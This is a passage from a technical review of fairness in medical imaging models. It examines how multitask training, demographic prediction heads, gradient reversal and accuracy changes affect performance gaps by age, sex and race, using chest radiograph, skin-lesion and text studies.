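The new heads reduced all three gaps and improved overall performance, although the encoder and its demographic information stayed the same. Replacing the head of a ResNet-50 had similar effects. Logistic regression, which is closest to the original head, also reduced the gaps for sex and age but had less effect on the gap for race. Among women with an effusion, the difference between the highest and lowest miss rates across racial groups fell from 2.3 to 1.0 points after the full procedure, which also selected additional training images.

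Two choices make the contribution of the trees hard to judge. Mottez and colleagues tuned the heads with a score that subtracted the sex, age and race gaps from overall performance, so they chose settings partly for their small gaps. They also measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence. For a model that guesses at random, this area equals the prevalence, which for cardiomegaly in CheXpert was 18.3% in Black patients and 11.5% in White patients. Some of the race gap would therefore exist even if the model ranked patients equally well in both groups.

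The evidence that heads matter is strongest for gaps in error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues found race gaps in FPR of about the usual size using linear heads on a random encoder, and a head can shift one group's scores using any demographic information in the features. The encoder is more likely to matter for gaps in AUROC, because a head cannot restore evidence of disease that the features have lost. If so, joint training could narrow an AUROC gap by improving the features for a small group, but leave the TPR gap unchanged or widen it as the model gets better at using prevalence.

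## Adding age, sex or race as a training task

Most of the networks in this section have one head for a disease and another for a demographic attribute, which is the second meaning of "multitask" given earlier. Researchers add the demographic head to change how the network encodes age, sex or race, whereas adding a second finding may change that encoding as a side effect. They can then vary the encoding while keeping the disease task the same, and see whether the subgroup gap changes with it.

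### How the extra head acts on the encoder

Take a network that detects effusion and give it a second head that predicts the patient's age. Both heads make predictions from the same features, and each has its own loss. Every training step updates three sets of weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L_{\text{disease}}, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\nabla_v L_{\text{age}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{disease}} + \gamma\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{age}}\big)$$

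Here $w$, $v$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the disease head, the age head and the encoder, and $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $\gamma$ appears only in the encoder's update. If $\gamma$ is positive, it pushes the encoder toward making age easier to predict. If it is zero, the age head learns from the features but does not affect them, so the disease model is an ordinary single-task model. If it is negative, it pushes the encoder toward making age harder to predict, which is the gradient reversal technique used in DANN.

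Suppose a feature has the value 0.5, the age head multiplies it by 1, and the patient's age is 1 on a standardized scale. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the feature is $2(0.5-1) = -1$. With a step size of 1, multiplying this derivative by 0.1 moves the feature up to 0.6, closer to the patient's age, while multiplying it by −0.1 moves the feature down to 0.4. In both cases, the age head's own weight changes in the direction that reduces the error.

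With a negative factor, the encoder is trained to increase the age head's loss while the head is trained to reduce it. If the head is too simple or learns too slowly, it can predict age poorly even though another classifier could still read age from the features, so a high loss doesn't show that the age information is gone. The usual check is to fit a new probe to the features after training.

### Shortcut testing

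In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) added age prediction as a training task to control how strongly a disease model encodes age. They reasoned that if the model uses age as a shortcut, changing this should change its performance gap between age groups. Because age can be a legitimate clue to disease, they say a model uses an attribute as a shortcut only if doing so affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

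Their main experiment used effusion models trained on the NIH data. They chose 25 factors between −0.1 and 0.1 and trained five models with each, 125 in total. They then fitted a linear probe for age to each encoder. Without an age head, the probe's average error was 11.9 years. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone. The probe errors for the 125 models covered most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

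Brown and colleagues measured the gap without dividing patients into age bands. They fitted two logistic regressions of the model's yes-or-no call on age, one among patients with an effusion and one among patients without. Their unfairness score $s$ is the average of the two slopes' absolute values, so the odds of a positive call change by a factor of about $e^{s\Delta a}$ over $\Delta a$ years. A score of 0.011 means the odds change by about 12% per decade. A 12% increase in the odds would raise a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.80 only to about 0.82, though Brown and colleagues describe such figures as differences in performance. The score can also miss a gap in which middle-aged patients do better or worse than both the young and the old.

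They ran the experiment on the original data and on two altered versions. In one, they strengthened the link between age and effusion by preferentially dropping older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one. In the other, they dropped patients to remove the link.

| Data | Mean age with / without effusion | AUROC, no age head | Unfairness, no age head | Rank correlation between age error and unfairness |
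|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Stronger age link | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

A larger age error means weaker age encoding, and a higher unfairness score means a larger gap. A negative correlation between the two means that models with weaker age encoding tended to have smaller gaps, as expected if they used age as a shortcut. This tendency was slight in the original data and strong in the data with the stronger age link, where gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness score and slightly reduced AUROC. In the balanced data, the correlation was positive but not significant. All three correlations exclude models with an AUROC below 0.8.

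The strength of encoding alone predicted the gap poorly. Among models with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average unfairness score was 0.0016 with balanced data and 0.0384 when age was more strongly linked to the label, a 24-fold difference. This helps to reconcile the strong correlations that Yang and colleagues found with Sharma's result that encoding did not predict reliance. The gap can rise and fall with the encoding when the training data stay the same, but across datasets the link between the attribute and the label can matter much more.

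The result also depends on the radiographic finding. For atelectasis, Brown and colleagues found no relation between age encoding and unfairness in the original data. For "No Finding", the relation was significant but reversed, and models that encoded age more strongly had smaller gaps. They suggest that these models made too little use of age. In data with a stronger age link, both labels showed the same pattern as effusion.

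A simulation with known shortcuts supports shortcut testing. Brown and colleagues trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones and added a small square whose color could correlate with the label. The test was significant in all 50 trials where the correlation was strong and in only 3 of 50 where it was weak. Shortcut testing therefore seems to detect strong shortcuts with few false alarms, but it does not measure how much of a gap a shortcut causes.

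### Race in cardiomegaly, and age in acne

Brown and colleagues also tested whether cardiomegaly models trained on CheXpert use race. In these data, cardiomegaly is more common in Black patients than in White patients. They measured encoding by the AUROC for predicting race. A higher value here means stronger encoding, so a positive correlation with the equalized-odds gap indicates a shortcut. The correlation was 0.469 (p < 0.001). Some models had a smaller gap than the ordinary ones and an equally good AUROC for cardiomegaly.

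A calibrated model that used the difference in prevalence could produce the same pattern. The lack of any gain in AUROC does not rule this out, because only about 9% of the training images from the two groups are of Black patients, and adjusting their scores correctly would hardly change the overall AUROC. Brown and colleagues call the effect a shortcut partly because they regard race as a social construct and therefore consider any use of it suspect.

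Brown and colleagues' last example is a dermatology model that chooses between 26 skin conditions and "other". Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model encoded age strongly. It was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Its unfairness score was between 0.058 and 0.076, which means the odds changed by a factor of about two per decade of age. But varying the age encoding did not significantly change the unfairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or errors in the labels.

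The acne result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its correlation is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and many of the factors left the age error almost unchanged, so age encoding may still have a small effect. The later paper *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites the study only as evidence that models often encode age or sex without this always driving unfair predictions.

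### When gradient reversal leaves the attribute in place

An experiment of this kind works only if the head changes the encoding. *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning* (Correa, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) applied gradient reversal to race in 137,985 radiographs from Emory University Hospital. In each round, the network first learned to predict both the radiology label and race, then took a second step using only the reversed race gradient. When Correa and colleagues applied this only to the layers most involved in predicting race and the layers after them, the ratio between two racial groups' TPRs for edema fell from 1.33 to 1.11. The ratios for the other three labels had started within the range they considered acceptable, 0.8 to 1.25.

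The AUROC for edema fell from 0.898 to 0.883 and precision from 0.503 to 0.457, so the smaller disparity came with somewhat worse performance. It is also unclear whether removing race reduced the disparity. The two steps used the same factor, 0.53, with opposite signs, so their effects on the encoder would largely cancel.

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, from 2026, contains a more informative comparison. It covers four CheXpert labels and eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. One version of the network has heads for all three attributes with a positive factor, and another uses DANN. The table gives averages over the four labels, in percent:

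| Training | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only | 83.80 | 15.41 | 5.95 |
| With demographic heads | 82.21 | 16.67 | 5.30 |
| DANN | 81.83 | 15.73 | 5.56 |

Both methods slightly lowered the AUROC and the AUROC gap and slightly raised the equalized-odds gap, although they should change the encoding in opposite directions. DANN removed very little demographic information. The accuracy of a new probe fell from 72.3% to 70.9% for age, from 86.2% to 86.0% for sex, and from 62.0% to 61.9% for ethnicity. The DANN results therefore do not show what would happen if a network encoded these attributes less. The table also has no estimate of variation between training runs, so differences of about one point could be due to chance.

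### Two studies of skin lesions

In *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness*, the 2024 study of skin lesions, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues assembled training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients were women, with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. On each set, they trained a ResNet-50 to detect malignancy in three ways: with no extra head, with a sex head whose loss counted as much as the disease loss, and with an adversarial sex head. The second method, which they call "reinforcing", corresponds to a factor of 1 in the notation above. They repeated each combination of training set and method with five random seeds and measured AUROC for men and women on a balanced test set.

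Without an extra head, the network did better on men when the training data were mostly or entirely male. Its performance on men and women did not differ significantly when the data were 50% or 75% female, and it did better on women when it had trained only on women. Raumanns and colleagues concluded that the reinforcing head had no significant effect on sex bias, but that the adversarial head eliminated the bias when the training data were entirely female.

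Neither conclusion is well supported. The significance tests compare men with women under one training method, so they do not test whether the sex head changed the gap. In the female-only case, every patient has the same sex label, so the head can always be right by predicting "female" without using the image. An adversarial head that has not learned to tell the sexes apart cannot remove that distinction. The adversarial network also ran in different software from the other two, which might account for some of the difference.

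In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment with training sets of 5% and 95% women. They also scaled every set to 4,412 lesions for training and validation, whereas the 2024 paper had listed sets of 4,412 to 8,824, with the balanced one largest. All three methods had similar overall AUROCs, between 0.79 and 0.85. Their summary is more favorable than the 2024 paper's. They report that both extra heads narrowed or eliminated gaps in balanced and female-majority data but helped little in male-majority data.

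The detailed results for the reinforcing head give less reason for optimism. The table shows which sex had the higher AUROC, and how well the sex head itself predicted sex:

| Women in training data | No extra head | With reinforcing sex head | AUROC of sex head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Men | Men | Not measured |
| 5% | Men | Men | 0.644 |
| 25% | Men | Men | 0.682 |
| 50% | Equal | Equal | 0.732 |
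| 75% | Equal | Equal | 0.691 |
| 95% | Equal | Equal | 0.612 |
| 100% | Women | Equal | Not measured |

In the balanced and mixed female-majority sets, the network without an extra head already performed about equally well for both sexes, so the sex head had no clear gap to close. The methods differ only in the last row, where the sex head could not learn to tell the sexes apart. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Neither study clearly shows a working reinforcing head closing an existing gap. According to one passage in the 2026 discussion, bias correction occurred only with the adversarial model in female-only data, which is also the 2024 conclusion.

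The remaining differences in interpretation may have several sources. The 2024 study relied on significance tests. In 2026, Raumanns and colleagues omitted these tests, arguing that they had too few runs for reliable results, and described the plots instead. A small difference that was "not significant" in 2024 could therefore be described as a narrower gap in 2026. The change in training set size could also matter.

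Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the reinforcing head failed in male-majority data because the data included too few women for it to learn to recognize sex. But the head recognized sex slightly less well with 95% women (0.612) than with 95% men (0.644), so this doesn't explain the difference between female-majority and male-majority data. They also suggest that a successful sex head pushes the encoder towards features that do not depend on sex, but a positive factor directly favors features that do.

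Both studies measured only AUROC, so they could have missed an effect on error rates. An extra head can widen the gaps in error rates while leaving AUROCs for disease almost unchanged, as in Glocker and colleagues' joint disease, race and sex network. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant sex gaps in AUROC in only one dataset, but a small AUROC gap does not imply equal error rates. Brown and colleagues measured error rates, so their evidence of shortcuts is compatible with the null result of 2024.

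The 2026 study also varied the age mix of its training sets, which were mostly younger, mostly older or balanced. AUROC was highest for patients aged 50 or under and generally declined with age, regardless of the training mix or method. Raumanns and colleagues think wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to classify in older skin. If so, an age head would not help much, because it adds no information about whether a lesion is malignant.

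### Borrowing demographic labels from another task

A network can also learn from demographic labels without predicting them. Aguirre and Dredze (2024), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, trained language models on two text tasks at once. They assumed that only one task had demographic labels and added a fairness penalty to that task. They tested whether sharing an encoder would also improve fairness on the other task, which they call the target.

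Their penalty uses the smallest $\epsilon$ for which

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid A=g,\, Y=y)}{P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid A=g',\, Y=y)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

holds for every pair of groups $g$ and $g'$, every true label $y$ and every prediction $\hat{y}$. Equalized odds means $\epsilon = 0$. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, one group's rate can be up to 28% higher than another's. With target task A and auxiliary task B, the joint loss is in essence

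$$L = L_A + L_B + \lambda\,\epsilon_B$$

The table gives $\epsilon$ on the target task. The first two tasks use hospital notes and compare men with women. The next two compare racial groups, and the last two compare groups defined by both age and gender.

| Target task | Alone | Alone, with penalty | Joint, no penalty | Joint, penalty on other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
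| Diagnoses (28 labels) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Toxic posts | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Topic of reviews | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The borrowed penalty reduced $\epsilon$ on all six tasks compared with training on the target task alone, and on five of them it did better than a penalty on the target task itself. The F1 score was never more than 0.9 points below that of the model trained alone. Training on the two tasks at the same time mattered, since for toxic posts $\epsilon$ was 0.80 with joint training but 1.42 when the model was trained first on the penalized task and then on the target.

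However, Aguirre and Dredze chose the penalized models for low $\epsilon$ on the target task's validation data, among those that kept at least 95% of the baseline's performance, but chose the unpenalized models by F1 score alone. This difference favors the penalized models, and measuring $\epsilon$ requires the demographic labels that the method is meant to do without. In a second analysis of four tasks, they chose models by fairness on the auxiliary task instead. The penalized models then had a larger gap than single-task models on two of the tasks, and a larger gap than unpenalized multitask models on three. A radiograph version might use race labels from MIMIC-CXR to train a classifier for the NIH data, which has none, but it would face the same difficulty in choosing a model.

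### What carries over to adding findings

Brown and colleagues found that the age gap for effusion in the original NIH data was only weakly related to age encoding, although the encoding varied over most of its possible range. Adding 13 findings would probably change the encoding less than adding a head trained specifically on age. If joint training greatly changed the age gap for effusion in these data, the cause would therefore probably be something other than age encoding, such as better disease features or a different use of age by the disease head.

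The same change in encoding could have a larger effect on the race gap for cardiomegaly. Stronger encoding of age might narrow the age gap for "No Finding". The average effect across all 14 labels could therefore be close to zero even if joint training had sizable effects on individual findings.

These predictions assume that it does not matter how the encoder comes to represent age. Training with an age head strengthens any feature that helps to predict age, such as changes in the bones. Training on edema and cardiomegaly labels strengthens features that help to detect those diseases, and some of those features are also more common in older patients. Two encoders could therefore allow equally accurate age predictions but give an effusion head very different information. A demographic head also adds no disease labels, so it cannot reproduce the AUROC gains that joint training on findings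 can bring.

In this section, only Aguirre and Dredze's joint training without a penalty shows the effect of adding an ordinary task, with no demographic labels in training. Compared with training on each task alone, it lowered $\epsilon$ on four of the six tasks and raised it on two. Their second analysis repeats this comparison for four tasks, and the effect changes direction on two of them. For the topic of reviews, joint training raised $\epsilon$ to 1.52 in the first analysis but lowered it from 1.42 to 1.10 in the second. For diagnoses, it lowered $\epsilon$ from 0.28 to 0.27 in the first but raised it from 0.24 to 0.29 in the second. If radiograph models vary as much, a comparison of one effusion model with one 14-finding model could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

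## Telling a fairness effect from an accuracy effect

Training one network on several findings usually changes its accuracy, sometimes by a lot. In Achituve and colleagues' experiment on the NIH data, joint training raised the AUROC for emphysema from 0.633 to 0.880. A change in accuracy can widen or narrow a subgroup gap even if sharing an encoder affects every group in the same way. If the joint model has a smaller gap, researchers therefore need to check whether an equally large gain in accuracy from another source would have narrowed the gap as much.

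### How accuracy alone changes a gap

Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 among patients with the finding, and another with the same standard deviation among patients without it. If $d$ is the distance between the two means, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Suppose also that $d$ is 1.2 in group A and 1.0 in group B with single-task training, and that joint training adds 0.8 to both.

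| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, single-task | 0.802 | 0.760 | 0.042 |
| AUROC, joint | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.023 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.20, single-task | 0.640 | 0.563 | 0.077 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.20, joint | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.046 |

The two groups gained equally and their separations are still 0.2 apart, but the AUROC gap has nearly halved. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so each further gain in separation adds less to it. If the separations differ by a small amount $\delta$ around an average of $d$, then

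$$\text{AUROC gap} \approx \frac{\delta\, e^{-d^2/4}}{2\sqrt{\pi}}$$

The ratio of the two groups' miss rates can move the other way. The single-task model misses the finding 21% more often in group B than in group A, and the joint model misses it 37% more often.

The example also depends on what "gaining equally" means. If joint training multiplied both separations by 5/3 instead, group A would again reach an AUROC of 0.921, but group B would reach only 0.881, and the gap would still be about 0.04. When separations change in proportion, the gap is largest at an AUROC of about 0.84 and shrinks on either side, so it can shrink because a model got much better or much worse. For example, halving the original separations gives AUROCs of 0.664 and 0.638 and a gap of 0.026.

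Labelling errors can have the opposite effect to the ceiling. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "No Finding". The radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels, and agreement was lowest for patients over 80. Let $r_g$ be the share of positive labels in group $g$ that are correct, and assume that the model scores wrongly labelled images like any other negatives. A model with a true AUROC of $A$ then has a measured AUROC of

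$$r_g A + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r_g)$$

If 70% of the positive labels are correct in one group and 60% in the other, the measured AUROC gap can widen even though the model performs equally well for both groups. For example, when the true AUROC rises from 0.85 to 0.95 in both groups, the measured gap grows from 0.035 to 0.045.

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give an example of the ceiling in real data in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a DenseNet-121 jointly on five CheXpert findings. On the training images, its average AUROC was 0.950 for men and 0.953 for women, and the sex gap averaged 0.002 per finding. On about 45,000 held-out images, the average AUROC was 0.753 for both sexes, and the gap averaged 0.007 per finding. The gap rose to 0.047 on the official test set, but that set has only 234 images, so much of the increase could be due to chance.

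### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticizes levelling down, which narrows a gap by making better-served groups worse off without benefiting the others. Lowering one group's performance is a different choice, and sometimes a defensible one, when it is the only way to raise another's.

Common fairness measures can improve through levelling down, where the gap between groups shrinks because performance gets worse. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier that predicts at random satisfies equalized odds, just as a perfect one does. A training method that makes a network's predictions more random will therefore improve its fairness score.

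Zhang and colleagues found this in chest radiographs when they tested nine methods for improving fairness on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with separate models for "No Finding", pneumothorax and fracture. Three of the methods add a penalty for unequal scores among patients with the same label. The first uses an adversary trained to identify the patient's group, the second compares the groups' whole score distributions, and the third compares only their average scores. With a penalty weight of zero, all three reduce to ordinary training on data balanced by group.

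For "No Finding" and race, Zhang and colleagues then gradually increased the weight. At high weights, all three methods reached equalized odds, but the AUROC fell sharply and calibration worsened in every group. No weight improved overall performance for any group, because any rise in the true positive rate came with a rise in the false positive rate. When they chose models by worst-group AUROC, they ended up with low weights, and the gaps remained. None of the nine methods significantly outperformed simple balancing for the worst-served group.

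This conflicts less than it seems to with the more encouraging results of Yang and colleagues for cardiomegaly, because Zhang and colleagues did not test cardiomegaly. For "No Finding", smaller gaps came with drawbacks in both studies.

Zietlow and colleagues explain why fairness penalties often fail in deep networks. A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so a penalty has almost no gap to reduce there. The gap on new images comes mainly from variance, which is larger for groups with less data. Cherepanova and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their network for five findings, an equalized-odds penalty left the average sex gap on held-out images at 0.007, while the average AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.739 for men and 0.742 for women.

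Joint training on findings has no such penalty, and by reducing variance it could help the groups with the least data. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) calls this levelling up. If a model works worse for children than for adults, for example, levelling up means improving it for children. But joint training can also level down, for instance if the model has too little capacity for all the findings and performance drops more for the better-served group. Both effects can narrow the gap, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show which one occurred.

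### A foundation model with lower accuracy and larger gaps

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) audited an encoder that its developers had pretrained on more than 800,000 chest radiographs, most of them from India. Outside users could obtain the encoder's features but not change its weights. Glocker and colleagues used CheXpert images to train three multi-finding heads of different sizes on these features. They compared the heads with a 14-finding DenseNet-121 that they had trained end to end on the same images in an earlier study.

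The comparison used Youden's $J$, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, at an overall false positive rate of 0.20, on a test set balanced as in the earlier study. The models built on the foundation model had a lower $J$ than the DenseNet-121, especially for cardiomegaly. Their performance also varied more between groups. Compared with each model's average over all subgroups, $J$ was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "No Finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on effusion.

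Glocker and colleagues attribute the disparities to bias in the encoder's features. Along the three directions of greatest feature variation, which mainly separated diseases, the foundation model showed significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups, and the DenseNet-121 in 4. The researchers add that freezing the encoder may have contributed, since training the heads could not correct its features.

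Lower accuracy is another possible explanation. In the example with normal curves, the difference in separation between the groups is the same in both models, but group B's $J$ is 3.5% below the two-group average in the more accurate model and 9.6% below it in the less accurate one. Using a percentage also makes a weak model look less equal, because a shortfall of 0.05 is 7.7% of an average $J$ of 0.65 but 10% of an average of 0.50. How much of the audit's disparity arose this way depends on how much the models differed in accuracy. A DenseNet-121 from an earlier point in training, with the same average $J$ as the foundation model, would have been a useful third model.

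A hospital choosing between these models has reason enough to prefer the other one, whatever the explanation, because the foundation model performed worse overall and its shortfall was greatest for particular groups. The explanation matters for finding out whether large-scale pretraining causes unequal performance.

### Total and direct effects

The same distinction applies to joint training. Its total effect on a gap includes whatever happens because accuracy changes. Its direct effect is what remains when accuracy is fixed at some level $m$. With $G$ for the gap,

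$$\text{total effect} = E[G(\text{joint})] - E[G(\text{single})]$$

$$\text{direct effect at } m = E[G(\text{joint}, m)] - E[G(\text{single}, m)]$$

In the simplest case, where the gap changes by $c$ for each unit of accuracy, the total effect is the direct effect plus $c$ times the change in accuracy. The direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Suppose joint training raises AUROC by 0.03, and each 0.01 increase in AUROC narrows the gap by 0.003. The increase in accuracy alone would then narrow the gap by 0.009. If the gap narrows by only 0.005, the direct effect widens it by 0.004.

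A hospital should care about the total effect because it uses the whole model on its patients. The direct effect matters to anyone who wants to understand what a shared encoder does, and to a developer who could reach the same accuracy another way, for example by tuning the single-task models more carefully.

The direct effect is much harder to estimate, because accuracy depends on both the training scheme and other things that affect the gap. Comparing only models with equal accuracy can therefore create a difference in the gap that the scheme did not cause. In the following example, half of the training runs under each scheme happen to rely on age, which makes the model more accurate but widens the age gap.

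| Training | Relies on age | AUROC | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | No | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Single-task | Yes | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Joint | No | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Joint | Yes | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The average gap is 0.065 under both training schemes, and the scheme has no direct or total effect on it. But a researcher who compares only the models with an AUROC of 0.82 will find a gap of 0.08 with single-task training and 0.05 with joint training, because the single-task models in that comparison rely on age and the joint models do not. Adjusting for reliance on age would remove this collider bias here, but joint training may change that reliance, in which case the adjustment would also remove part of the effect under study.

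### Judging the total effect

The simplest safeguard is to report each group's change in performance. If $A_g$ is the AUROC in group $g$, the change is

$$\Delta_g = A_g^{\text{joint}} - A_g^{\text{single}}$$

and the gap between groups A and B changes by $\Delta_A - \Delta_B$. Gains of 0.04 and 0.01 widen the gap by 0.03, although both groups benefit. Losses of 0.04 and 0.01 narrow it by 0.03, although both groups are worse off.

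With 14 findings and several attributes, there are too many of these changes to take in at once, but averaging across findings can hide gaps on individual ones. Cherepanova and colleagues trained one network to reduce the loss of whichever sex had the higher loss. Its average test AUROC was 0.840 for both men and women, but the sex gap for individual findings still averaged 0.049, because men had the higher AUROC for some findings and women for others. Reducing the gap for one attribute can also widen it for another. A penalty on the difference in loss between the sexes reduced the average sex gap on the test set from 0.047 to 0.028 but increased the disparity between age groups.

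Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, turned the per-group changes into a criterion. They regard a wider gap as harmless if overall performance improves and no group loses. In its strict form, a new model has to satisfy

$$A^{\text{new}} - A^{\text{baseline}} \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_g \big(A_g^{\text{new}} - A_g^{\text{baseline}}\big) \ge 0$$

They applied this to four networks, each trained jointly on all 14 MIMIC-CXR findings. The baseline used only the image, a second network also received the patient's race, a third had a head that predicted race, and a fourth used gradient reversal to remove race. The experiment therefore varied the use of race and not the number of findings. For lung lesions, the network that received race had a larger gap than the baseline but a higher AUROC in every racial group. Gradient reversal narrowed the gap but lowered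 AUROC in at least one group. Comparing only the gaps would favour the fourth network over the second. The head that predicted race had no consistent effect.

The result for the second network is surprising. If the findings head is a single linear layer, as the paper describes it, giving it a patient's race adds the same amount to every score within a racial group, which cannot change the group's AUROC. Any AUROC gain within a group must have come from changes in the encoder during training, or from chance.

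Chance can seriously distort a criterion that depends on the smallest change in any group. If a new model made no real difference to any of five groups, and the errors in the five estimates were independent, all five changes would be non-negative in only one of 32 trials on average. Belhadj and colleagues had 3,403 test images and kept any group with at least five positive and five negative cases. A group with five positives and 200 negatives would qualify, and an AUROC of 0.80 for that group would have a standard error of about 0.12.

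The criterion also depends on the baseline, because it favours whichever model is already in use. If joint training raises the AUROC by 0.03 in group A and lowers it by 0.01 in group B, then under it a hospital using single-task models should not switch, because group B would lose, and a hospital using the joint model should not switch back, because group A would lose. Belhadj and colleagues also warn that the criterion may favour larger groups, and they recommend using it alongside other measures.

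Later methods build the no-harm condition into training. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* proposes separate features and classifiers for demographic groups, applied only where they do no harm. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm* has a similar goal but does not require demographic labels in training. A drawback of splitting the data by group is that each model learns from fewer patients. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one model trained on balanced data sometimes did better than a separate model for each group.

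A performance floor does not need a baseline. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a stated level, such as a true positive rate of 0.80. Worsening a group that is already above the floor does not help meet it. But a model can meet a floor on the true positive rate by classifying everyone as positive, so a second floor on the true negative rate is also needed. A floor also does not measure differences between groups above it, and someone has to choose the level.

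A model's worst-group performance is the highest floor that it meets for every group. In the first example of this section, worst-group AUROC rises from 0.760 to 0.898, which reflects the benefit to group B better than the change in the gap does. Zhang and colleagues give another reason to prefer this measure. A developer can always turn a model with the best possible worst-group performance into one that performs equally across groups by lowering performance for the other groups, but the reverse is much harder.

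### Holding accuracy fixed

To estimate the direct effect, a researcher can train many models under each scheme and compare the gaps between demographic groups in models with the same AUROC. Apart from collider bias, the main difficulty is finding models that match. For emphysema in Achituve and colleagues' experiment, this would require a much better single-task model or a deliberately weakened joint one.

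The direct effect can depend on how the researcher weakens a model. Training on fewer images probably lowers accuracy most for groups that had few images to begin with. Stopping early may instead lower it for patients whose disease is hard to see, whatever their group. The two methods could therefore produce joint models with the same AUROC but different gaps.

Overall AUROC is also a poor quantity to match models on if one group supplies 90% of the images. It then mostly reflects that group's performance, so matching on it holds the larger group's performance constant but not the smaller group's. Overall AUROC includes comparisons between patients from different groups, so a model can raise it by using differences in prevalence between groups, without ranking patients any better within a group. The average of the within-group AUROCs avoids both problems.

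Another option is to correct for the ceiling by converting each group's AUROC back into a separation:

$$d_g = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_g)$$

In the first example, the gap is 0.2 on this scale before and after joint training because the scores are normally distributed and the separation grows equally in both groups. If the separations grow in proportion, their ratio stays constant instead. The conversion also magnifies noise at high accuracy. An error of 0.01 in the AUROC changes the separation by about 0.05 when the AUROC is 0.78, but by 0.10 when it is 0.92.

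Regression uses all the models instead of only the matched ones. For model $i$,

$$\text{gap}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{joint}_i + \beta_2\,\text{AUROC}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\text{joint}_i$ is 1 for joint models and 0 for single-task ones, and $\beta_1$ estimates the direct effect. Collider bias affects this estimate too. The straight line is a further weakness, because a gap can rise and then fall as accuracy increases. If the two schemes' AUROCs do not overlap, the estimate also rests entirely on extrapolation. Finally, a chance error that raises group A's measured AUROC raises both the overall AUROC and the gap, which makes the two look related. Measuring them on separate halves of the test set would avoid that.

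Comparing Pareto fronts does not require a straight-line relationship between accuracy and the gap. If the gap is on the vertical axis and the joint-training front lies below the single-task front throughout, joint training gives a smaller gap at any accuracy both can reach. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang et al., 2023 preprint) also plots the gap against worst-group AUROC, which makes levelling down visible. Often, however, the fronts do not settle which model to choose, because one is more accurate and the other is fairer. In *U-Fair*, for example, reweighting the tasks by gender improved fairness but lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.80.

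Pareto fronts become less useful as findings are added. With an accuracy and a gap for each of 14 findings, one model has to be at least as good as another on all 28 measures to beat it. If the measures were independent and the models equally good on average, one of the two would beat the other in about one in 134 million comparisons, so nearly every model would be on the front.

It is also possible to fix the gap and compare accuracy. *FairMT* (2025), a method for training on several tasks, treats fairness as a constraint. It minimizes

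$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t L_t + \eta\, h$$

where the task weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, $h$ measures the violation of the fairness constraint, and $\eta$ sets the cost of that violation. Joint and single-task models trained under the same constraint could then differ in accuracy. But if the constraint applies only to training images, Zietlow and colleagues' objection applies here too, and the gaps may differ on new patients.

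### Comparing with single-task baselines

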